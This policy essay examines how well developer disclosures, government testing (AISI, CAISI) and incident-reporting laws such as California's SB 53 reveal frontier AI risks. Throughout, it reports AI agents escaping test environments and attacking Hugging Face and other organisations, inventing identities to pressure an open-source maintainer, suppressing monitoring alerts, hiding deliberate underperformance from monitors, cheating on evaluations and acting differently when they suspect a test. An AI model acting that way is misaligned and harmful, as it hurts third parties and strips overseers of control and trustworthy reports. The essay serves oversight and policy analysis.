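The broadest comparison of developers' disclosures is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a Stanford-led annual study. It scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for what they disclosed about their flagship models. The average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but see little reward for a high one.

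Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added new questions and scored some companies, including xAI, for the first time. The index also relies partly on self-reporting. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports on their own models, and the research team compiled the other six reports, including those for Anthropic and xAI.

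The total score is a poor measure of tail risk. Stanford HAI lists four subjects on which the whole industry is opaque: training data, training compute, how people use the models, and the effects on society. Figures on compute would help officials apply their thresholds, and figures on use might expose some misuse. But a company could publish everything about all four and never mention whether its model can help design a pathogen. IBM earned its 95 for Granite 3.3, a model well behind the frontier. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* also found that four companies selling mainly to other businesses got about five times as many points as the rest for "upstream" matters, such as data and computing. Business customers may well want to know where training data came from, but a government worried about mass casualties would ask different questions.

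METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is narrower and more relevant to the worst risks. It assessed one severe risk, that AI agents working inside a company might act against the company's wishes, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the same four weeks. Because one outside team asked the questions, the findings are easier to compare than those in four system cards that each follow a company's own plan. All four companies took part voluntarily, and xAI, which tied for last in the Stanford index, was not among them.

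The index scored models from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has improved disclosure. The next edition could, at least for the public documents, if the researchers keep the questions consistent and report the scores for those on severe risk separately.

### Late, thin and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller account of its safety tests near the end of April. The delay led British lawmakers to question whether Google had kept its public promises (Stanford University, 2025). That August, sixty of them signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting them.

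Meta also published no technical report that spring for Llama 4, its flagship. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, explaining that the model was not at the frontier. In July xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report. Researchers at rival laboratories complained publicly before xAI published one in August.

Anyone could see, without inside information, that the model was on sale and the document was missing. Such cases are easy to handle under the law. A large developer that released a new frontier model in California today without a transparency report would risk a fine. OpenAI's explanation would no longer be enough by itself, because the legal test depends on training compute, whatever the company thinks of its model.

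A thin report is hard to spot because readers cannot see which tests are missing. When a company uses a model internally, there is also no launch date to alert outsiders. If the company failed to send California a summary of the risks from that internal use, the public could not tell, and the state might not notice either.

### Accusations of broken promises

SB 53 makes it an offence for a large developer to ignore its own published framework. In February 2026, a few weeks after the law took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing so, *Fortune* reported. OpenAI had rated the cyber abilities of its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "high". The group argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, which the company had not applied.

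OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant the requirement to apply only when a model had both high cyber ability and the capacity to work alone for long periods, and that its tests suggested the model lacked that capacity. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

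Both sides of the larger disagreement can cite this case as support. Outsiders compared two public documents, found an apparent contradiction and made the company explain itself, which is how California's legislators hoped the law would work. But the dispute was about what OpenAI meant by a sentence it had written. If courts accept a developer's later interpretation of a vague commitment, developers can reduce their legal risk by keeping their commitments vague.

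Anthropic has a detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate "frontier compliance framework" written for legal purposes. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, says the framework is weaker and contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. He also criticises Anthropic for dropping the voluntary policy's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defended both decisions as necessary for flexibility.

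Calvin claims that Anthropic's framework contains almost no commitments on internal deployment, not that Anthropic broke it. Under SB 53, a developer can move its firmest commitments into a separate document that the state may not be able to enforce. This is stronger evidence against the trusting view than OpenAI's ambiguous sentence is.

### Dangers nobody looked for

Readers can usually believe a company that reports finding a danger, but a report of finding none is only as reliable as the search behind it. Anthropic's widest search for break-ins, described in its assessment of the incidents, first scanned transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan had flagged. This was a sensible way to look for models that had got onto real networks, but it could miss a model that quietly did poor work on safety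 research, because such a transcript need not contain a web address. The company also relied on one of its own models to judge the conduct of others.

OpenAI makes a similar distinction in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026). It classes its standard tests under "known risks" and looks for other risks through monitoring and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. It also explains where each method falls short, which helps governments decide what to ask next but does not show how often the methods miss something.

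Planted cases could test whether a developer's monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour. An outside team could insert 60 examples into the company's logs without telling the monitoring staff, then count how many the staff find. If they found all 60, they would probably miss fewer than 5 per cent of cases of that kind. If they found only 30, the company's claim that "we have seen no severe misalignment" would deserve much less weight. The result would depend on how closely the planted cases resembled real ones, and the test could not cover kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has imagined.

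Choosing tests after seeing the results is easier to prevent. Medical researchers register a trial before it begins so that they cannot later hide an unwelcome outcome. A developer could likewise file its list of planned tests with a regulator before training ends, and account for each one at release. Officials could also routinely compare the full and public versions of a report and state whether any deletion changes the conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's research speed-up. They would not have to reveal what the deleted passages contained.

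The slowest check is to compare developers' reports with what happens later. Whenever a serious incident comes to light, officials could look up whether the developer had missed the danger, rated it low or given fair warning in its latest report before the incident. A few years of such comparisons would show which companies' reassurances deserve belief. There would be little evidence about the most extreme outcomes, but near misses are more common, and if a company regularly fails to foresee those, officials have reason to distrust its estimates of anything worse.

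## Does government testing reveal the worst risks?

Government testers can look for dangers that a developer missed or left out of its reports. In 2026 AISI found, in one case by accident, behaviour that the models' developers had not described. Much of what AISI and CAISI have published about particular models measures hacking skill, and they have published less about loss of control.

### An attack on real people

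On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Testers had been running an exercise in which AI agents attack a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused.

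AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them in a single run and Mythos 5 took the other 17, so nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs must have included unauthorised actions.

That rate of about one in five is hard to generalise from. Some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left on GitHub, the site hosting the project, so the runs influenced one another. AISI also left the internet open so that agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters. In a number of runs, it worded the task so that the agent wrongly believed there was no permitted solution. But some agents behaved the same way when they could have solved the task as intended, and nobody had told any of the agents to deceive people.

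Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed break-ins by their own models that summer, but AISI had never before seen a model try to manipulate real people. Luck played a large part in the discovery, because AISI had designed the exercise to compare two simulated networks, and general security monitoring detected the misbehaviour only after about three days. AISI is now restricting internet access in such tests and adding monitoring that can stop a run.

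### A second test, and a different answer

AISI then built a test around what had gone wrong. In the test, an agent faces a hard hacking task, earlier attempts have failed, and someone seems to have left internet access on by mistake. Other language models simulate the outside world, so no attack can reach anyone.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations before OpenAI released the model in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 simulations, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

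In its own test, OpenAI placed a vulnerable server, which the model had no permission to attack, beside difficult hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the server in about 60 per cent of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. In late September, however, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

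Both results may be right, since the two tests gave Astra different temptations. Astra also often suspected that the outside world in AISI's test was fake, and AISI does not yet know how much that affected its behavior. But an official who had seen only OpenAI's test would have had no reason to worry about this kind of attack. OpenAI released Astra anyway and included AISI's finding in the system card.

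### Measuring hacking skill

AISI's main test of hacking skill is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. The table compares the Astra test with two evaluations that used this network.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester and date | AISI, April 2026 | AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | AISI, before the September 2026 release |
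| Task | Take over the simulated network | The same | A hacking exercise with outside targets off limits |
| Limit | 100 million tokens per attempt | The same | "Limited" testing time |
| Access | Not described in detail | A hosted version, with its own safeguards | Included the model's raw reasoning |
| Human comparison | About 20 hours for an expert | The same | None |
| Result | Full takeover in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Full takeover in 1 of 10; 17 steps on average | Attacks outside the exercise in 60 of 499 simulations |

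Anthropic had already restricted Mythos because of its hacking ability, so AISI's result mainly confirmed the risk independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reported that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks. AISI estimated the 20 hours rather than timing an actual expert.

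Governments probably got more information from the Kimi K3 test that the developer could not have given them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the joint assessment on 23 July, so officials had a few days' warning before anyone could download the model. Kimi K3 performed well below the best American models, which averaged 28.5 steps, but its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The assessment covered only cyber abilities.

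Repeated tests can also show how long governments have before a dangerous ability becomes freely available. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On hacking alone, AISI put it and another open-weight model, GLM-5.2, only four to seven months behind. A government that planned around CAISI's broader figure might prepare too slowly for cyberattacks.

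### Did officials or developers act on the results?

AISI's testing of GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to update its safeguards. In six hours, AISI's testers developed a universal jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards that works on many different requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version of the updated safeguards worked.

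The American record is less encouraging. Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos, on 9 June 2026. A source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government had not objected (Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) cites a source who said pre-release testing with the government was complete. Amazon researchers then used Fable 5 to get information on how to conduct a cyberattack. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials, and on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

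The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 on 30 June, and AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes the jailbreak that prompted them as fixed. If the anonymous sources are right, officials may have missed a serious weakness that a customer found within three days, or they may have known about it and thought it minor. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports a response from Anthropic that supports the second explanation. Anthropic said that other models, including its own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerability and produce an exploit. Either way, the government seems to have acted on the companies' calls rather than its own test results.

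Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first request of its kind before a launch. OpenAI agreed and did not release the model widely until 9 July. According to AlgeriaTech, CAISI reviewed the model before the wider release. But the White House was still building its testing framework when it made the request, so a test result is unlikely to have prompted the request. CAISI appears not to have published its findings.

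Officials can also delay acting on a result. A former State Department official writes in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the results sat for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do.

### Six levels of access

What testers can discover depends heavily on what the developer gives them.

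| Access | Severe risks it can expose | What it leaves hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Dangerous help that any customer could get | Abilities behind the model's refusals |
| Use without safeguards | Skill at hacking or at designing weapons | Whether the model is holding back |
| Reasoning traces, the model's written working | Plans to deceive, or suspicion of being in a test | Reasoning the model does not write down |
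| Fine-tuning, or further training | Abilities an attacker could add or restore | How the original model behaves in real use |
| Weights | Warning signs in the model's internal activity | What the model has already done inside the company |
| Internal records | Past misbehaviour, near misses and failures of monitoring | Abilities nobody has tried to use, and events nobody recorded |

Safeguards can greatly change a test result. In OpenAI's tests, Astra with its normal safeguards completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit, which is code that proves a software flaw is usable. A less restricted version for vetted defenders completed 92 per cent. A tester with an ordinary account could easily have concluded that the model was bad at writing exploits.

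Reasoning traces help testers distinguish a mistake from a deliberate act. In AISI's simulation, Astra sometimes asked for permission, received only an automated message and went ahead anyway. Its raw reasoning showed that in some of these cases it had identified the message as automated. Ordinary customers get only summaries of the reasoning, and AISI found that up to 80 per cent of these summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

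Reasoning traces are becoming less reliable. AISI asked models to follow constraints on how they wrote their reasoning, and Astra complied in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can also do much harder mathematics than earlier models without writing any reasoning. A model with both abilities could plan something harmful and show little sign of it in its written reasoning.

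Fine-tuning matters most for models that anyone can download, because attackers can do it too. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but further training might undo its effect. If it did, testers who had only asked the model questions would have thought it safer than it was. Testers could also fine-tune a closed model to check whether it was deliberately underperforming, since training on correct answers may bring out a hidden ability.

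Officials who have a model's weights can test it on their own computers without the developer seeing the questions. They can also study its internal activity, which OpenAI already monitors for signs that Astra is about to produce something harmful. In the January-to-May example, testers who had the weights in April might provoke the behaviour recorded in the March logs, but they would need the company's records to learn that it had already happened. AISI has come closer to this by testing some companies' internal monitoring systems, but checking whether a monitor works is different from reading what it has recorded.

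### Why a reassuring result is weak evidence

Testers often have very little time. Apollo Research had three days with Astra, and could read the model's reasoning on only two of them. AISI did not finish its tests of whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent. Short tests are especially likely to miss rare behaviour. If a model attacks outside targets in 2 of every 500 runs, a team that can do only 100 runs has about a one in three chance of seeing it. To have a 95 per cent chance, the team would need about 750 runs.

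The developer may also change the model after the test. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview a month after its first results. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that this version took over the simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Ten attempts is a small sample, so luck may explain part of the improvement. But a government relying on the April result would have thought the model could not complete the industrial attack.

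Testers may not find everything a model can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI has since found that raising such limits changes the measured ability of AI agents. When Irregular, a private security laboratory, tested Astra, the model made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI's staff gave Astra up to 64 helper agents, and after 29 hours it had broken into a test build of a widely used browser. After another 12 hours it could break into the official version. The targets were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but they suggest that outsiders with a smaller budget can miss a dangerous ability that the developer's staff can find.

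A model may behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in about half of Apollo's samples. Apollo therefore said that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way. Making tests more realistic helps, but does not solve the problem. When OpenAI re-ran real coding tasks in a simulation, Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original work, which was done by a mix of models. In one of AISI's own test environments, an AI agent worked out which organisation was running the test.

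The model could also deliberately do badly on tests. OpenAI told Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous subjects and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the answers Astra got wrong on purpose. Astra was following instructions, so this is evidence that it can hide an ability, not that it would do so without being told to. But OpenAI admits that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if it did.

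Officials have also concentrated on misuse. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the American tests will focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Misuse is easier to test than loss of control, because an evaluator can pose as a criminal and see how much help the model gives. To test for loss of control, evaluators have to guess what a model would do with powers and opportunities it does not yet have. AISI has run such tests and found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted, but it warned that it had tested only a narrow range of bad behaviour. Its most striking evidence about loss of control came instead from an exercise meant to measure hacking skill.

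### What a lower bound is worth

Most of these limits make a model look safer than it is. Defenders of testing can reply that a result is still useful because it shows the minimum a model can do. Once Mythos had taken over a simulated network, officials knew that such attacks were possible. They could tell companies to install security updates and restrict access to their systems without knowing the full extent of the model's abilities. Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts was also enough to show that anyone who could run the model would soon have this ability.

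This is a good argument when a test finds something. Testing is much less useful for showing that a model is safe, because when a test finds nothing, officials can learn almost nothing from a lower bound about the most the model could do. They need to know that before they allow a release or relax a safeguard.

Some scores are not reliable even as lower bounds. AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut may lack the skill the test was supposed to measure. Models can also remember solutions from their training data. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different, published flaw and used that instead. Testers have to read what the model did before they can trust a high score.

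### How to find out whether official tests add anything

With a few changes to what they already do, governments could measure how much their testing reveals. Before officials start testing, the developer could file its own results and its view of each severe risk. Officials could then count how often their tests contradicted the filing or found something missing from it, and record whether anyone changed a release, a safeguard or a policy as a result. The two Astra tests allow this comparison for one model and one kind of behaviour. A record covering 20 models would show whether that case was unusual.

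An outside team could also train some models to hide a dangerous ability, leave others unaltered, and see whether testers can tell them apart. AISI has already run an "auditing game" of this sort to compare ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance. If testers with their usual access could not identify the altered models, officials should not treat a low score on a test for dangerous abilities as evidence that a real model is safe.

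The simplest check is to repeat a test six months after release, on the same version of the model, with ten times the computing budget and the best techniques outsiders have discovered since. The difference between the two results would show how much the original test missed. If the difference were usually small, officials could put more trust in pre-release tests. If it were often large, they would do better to spend less on short pre-release tests and more on continued testing and access to developers' records.

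## Do incident reports reach the government in time?

Tests before release miss some dangers, so governments also need developers to tell them when something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked another company for two and a half days. California concluded that its law did not require a report.

### What counts as an incident

SB 53, in the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

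1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
4. A model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

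The first three kinds of incident require harm to have happened already, so only the fourth can apply beforehand. For the second, the harm must come from a danger on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to tell Cal OES unless someone got hurt.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already fit one of the four definitions, so it does not cover every near miss. If a developer lost control of a model that was about to kill someone but had not yet hurt anyone, the rule would apply only if the model had also deceived its developer.

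The report can be very brief. Cal OES's form must have fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry, lists the same four items for New York.

New York and Illinois copied California's definitions but shortened the general deadline to 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) calls this change a marked departure. Levi and colleagues explain that in Illinois the 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, so a company cannot delay the deadline by investigating further.

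| Rules | Events covered | Deadline for the first report | Must harm come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The four kinds above | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | For three of the four |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same four | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | For three of the four |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | The same four | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | For three of the four |
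| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Yes, but a serious breach is enough |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Damage to networks or data above a set size | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | Yes, but lost money or data is enough |

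The EU Code allows more time to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because an attack can spread while officials wait. Each deadline starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

China has the shortest deadlines, but its rules, in force since November 2025, treat AI like any other software. An ordinary company must report an incident if, for example, it exposes more than a million people's personal data or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Whoever runs the affected network must report it. If a Chinese developer's AI agent broke into another firm, the victim might have to report it within hours while the developer had no clear duty to report anything.

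### The attack on Hugging Face

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face detected an intruder that it suspected was an AI agent acting on its own. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July, about a week later, that its own system was responsible. The agents had been running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that was supposed to be isolated. They accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

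OpenAI's monitoring did not alert it to the attack. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The complaint describes hundreds of agents acting together. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the complaint's figure at about 700 and reports that OpenAI acknowledged in August that its models had also compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure.

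The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute's wording mostly supports that conclusion.

- **Weights:** Nobody has reported that the agents stole a frontier model's weights, and nobody was hurt.
- **Catastrophe:** The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the law associates with catastrophic risk. But five exposed datasets are nowhere near the scale of harm required.
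- **Loss of control:** OpenAI plainly lost control of the agents, but no one died or suffered an injury.
- **Deception:** This is the only definition that might have applied. The agents got around barriers meant to keep them off the internet, which is not necessarily deceiving the developer. The exception for tests would not clearly have excused OpenAI, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. A lawyer could then argue either way about whether the attack showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe.

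The hypothetical developer whose model breaks into another firm's network in June would be in much the same position. The deadlines in California and New York would apply only if the break-in injured someone or the model had deceived the developer in the way the fourth definition describes.

A later disclosure fits the fourth definition better. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) says OpenAI reported in early October that agents used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI may have reported this to Cal OES in confidence.

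With a broader definition alone, the state would not have learned of the attack much sooner. OpenAI learned of it no earlier than mid-July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired around the end of the month, more than a week after the company announced the attack publicly. A 72-hour deadline might have informed officials a few days before the announcement. That could have helped them warn other possible victims, but it would have been too late to stop the attack.

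### Why the law requires an injury

The injury requirement was a late change. In September 2025 the legislature narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this among the concessions to opponents. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* also attributes the words "death or bodily injury" to the new amendments. Without those words, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control.

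The requirement fits badly with the reason supporters gave for incident reporting. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* said governments need to hear of critical incidents in time to intervene before they become catastrophes. Officials cannot do that if the duty to report begins only once harm has occurred.

The vetoed SB 1047 would have given a developer 72 hours to report an event that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm", even if no one was injured. The listed events included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls. The Hugging Face attack fits both descriptions, though OpenAI could still have disputed whether it increased the risk of a critical harm. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, now says Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

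The narrower wording has the advantage of being clearer. Everyone can recognise an injury, whereas SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", and companies could read the term to include anything from a serious attack to an agent opening the wrong web page. But the narrower wording also leaves governments least informed about the events that might warn them of a catastrophe, which is a serious drawback for those worried about tail risk.

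### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, a month after disclosing the attack, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against in 2025. It wanted the law to set stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development and to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an expert who suspects that such rules would also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller competitors would struggle to pay for them. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

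Whatever OpenAI's motives, a monitoring duty would help developers detect attacks they would otherwise miss, while a shorter deadline would not. But a monitoring duty alone would not give the state more information. A company could detect every break-in and still not have to report any of them to Cal OES under the current definitions, so California would need to change those too.

It does not appear to have changed them by early December 2026. OpenAI made its proposal ten days before the legislative session ended, and the next session was due to begin on 7 December.

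### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

Since SB 53 did not require a report, state attorneys general used their general powers. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Alabama then issued a subpoena, which it announced on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served its own subpoena on 30 September.

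California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about both. It also alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped from the test environment and were misusing other people's resources.

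According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, which would leave more than 50 undisclosed. The state says that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered the subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

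These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. The count is hard to interpret without the list, because the 80 cases could include both attacks like the one on Hugging Face and agents that did little more than visit a public website. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. In the statement Boone quotes, Pusateri does not address the figure of 80 or the allegedly missing list.

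If the allegation is accurate, the state's investigation uncovered dozens of incidents that no public disclosure had mentioned, but not the details officials would need to learn from them. The state may now get more through evidence-gathering in the lawsuit, though this could take many months.

The complaint's heading cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. This affects the penalties. The state is seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, though it could be far higher if the court counted misled customers instead. If SB 53 had required a report of each case and OpenAI had filed none, the maximum penalty would have been $80 million. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations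 and change how it operates, which could matter more to the company than either sum.

### Who revealed the other incidents

The Hugging Face attack was one of at least nine cases or groups of cases that became public between July and October 2026. The table draws on Ortutay's timeline and sorts the cases by who revealed them first.

| First revealed by | What happened | When it happened | When it became public |
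|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which detected them | July | July |
| Developer | Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | Before the July review that found them | 30 July |
| Developer | A Meta model broke into another company during a test | Not given | 5 August |
| Developer, after a journalist's inquiry | Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test | May | 18 September |
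| Government | An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
| Developer | OpenAI agents used US securities regulator and census websites in unexpected ways | Not given | 25 September |
| Outside researcher | Agents that appeared to be OpenAI's tried and failed to hack a US Education Department site | Not given | 25 September |
| Outside researcher | Unidentified agents tried and failed to hack Canada's national archives | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September |
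| Developer | Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder | 18 July | 9 October |

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, made both of the discoveries by outsiders. It did not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, but said the tactics matched earlier activity that it had confidently attributed to the company. The British government itself revealed the attempted attack on an open-source project during AISI's tests.

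No public account credits a report under an incident law with revealing any of these cases. Confidential reports may exist, but Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the Medicare breach. He made the breach public 98 days after it happened, following a telephone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The false murder tip took 83 days to become public, and the first attempt on the Canadian archives took 123. California's 15-day reporting deadline and New York's 72-hour one differ by only 12 days, far less than any of these delays.

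Much of the longer delay probably came before the developer knew what had happened. METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). If the monitor misses an attack, no reporting deadline starts.

Victims and researchers can fill some of this gap. Cal OES accepts confidential incident reports from the public as well as from developers, so Hugging Face or Transluce could file one. The law requires the office to review developers' reports but provides only that it "may" review those from the public. Public reports deserve at least as much attention, since they can describe attacks that the developer has not discovered.

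### Reporting near misses

Aviation shows why a government might want reports of events that hurt nobody. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

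The US government set up a confidential reporting system for aviation in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details and circulates the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. Accidents and crimes are excluded. Separately, the law requires airlines to notify accident investigators immediately of certain dangerous events, such as a failure of the flight controls, even when everyone lands safely.

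A similar opportunity was missed in the AI incidents of 2026. An outside company, Irregular, was running both the tests in which Gemini broke into three companies in May and the test in which Meta's model broke out. Irregular's spokesperson said the Meta episode involved the same problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. If one developer had noticed and reported a break-in promptly, a government office could have told Irregular's other clients to check their tests. SB 53 did not require any developer to report such an event, and the other clients had to rely on public announcements.

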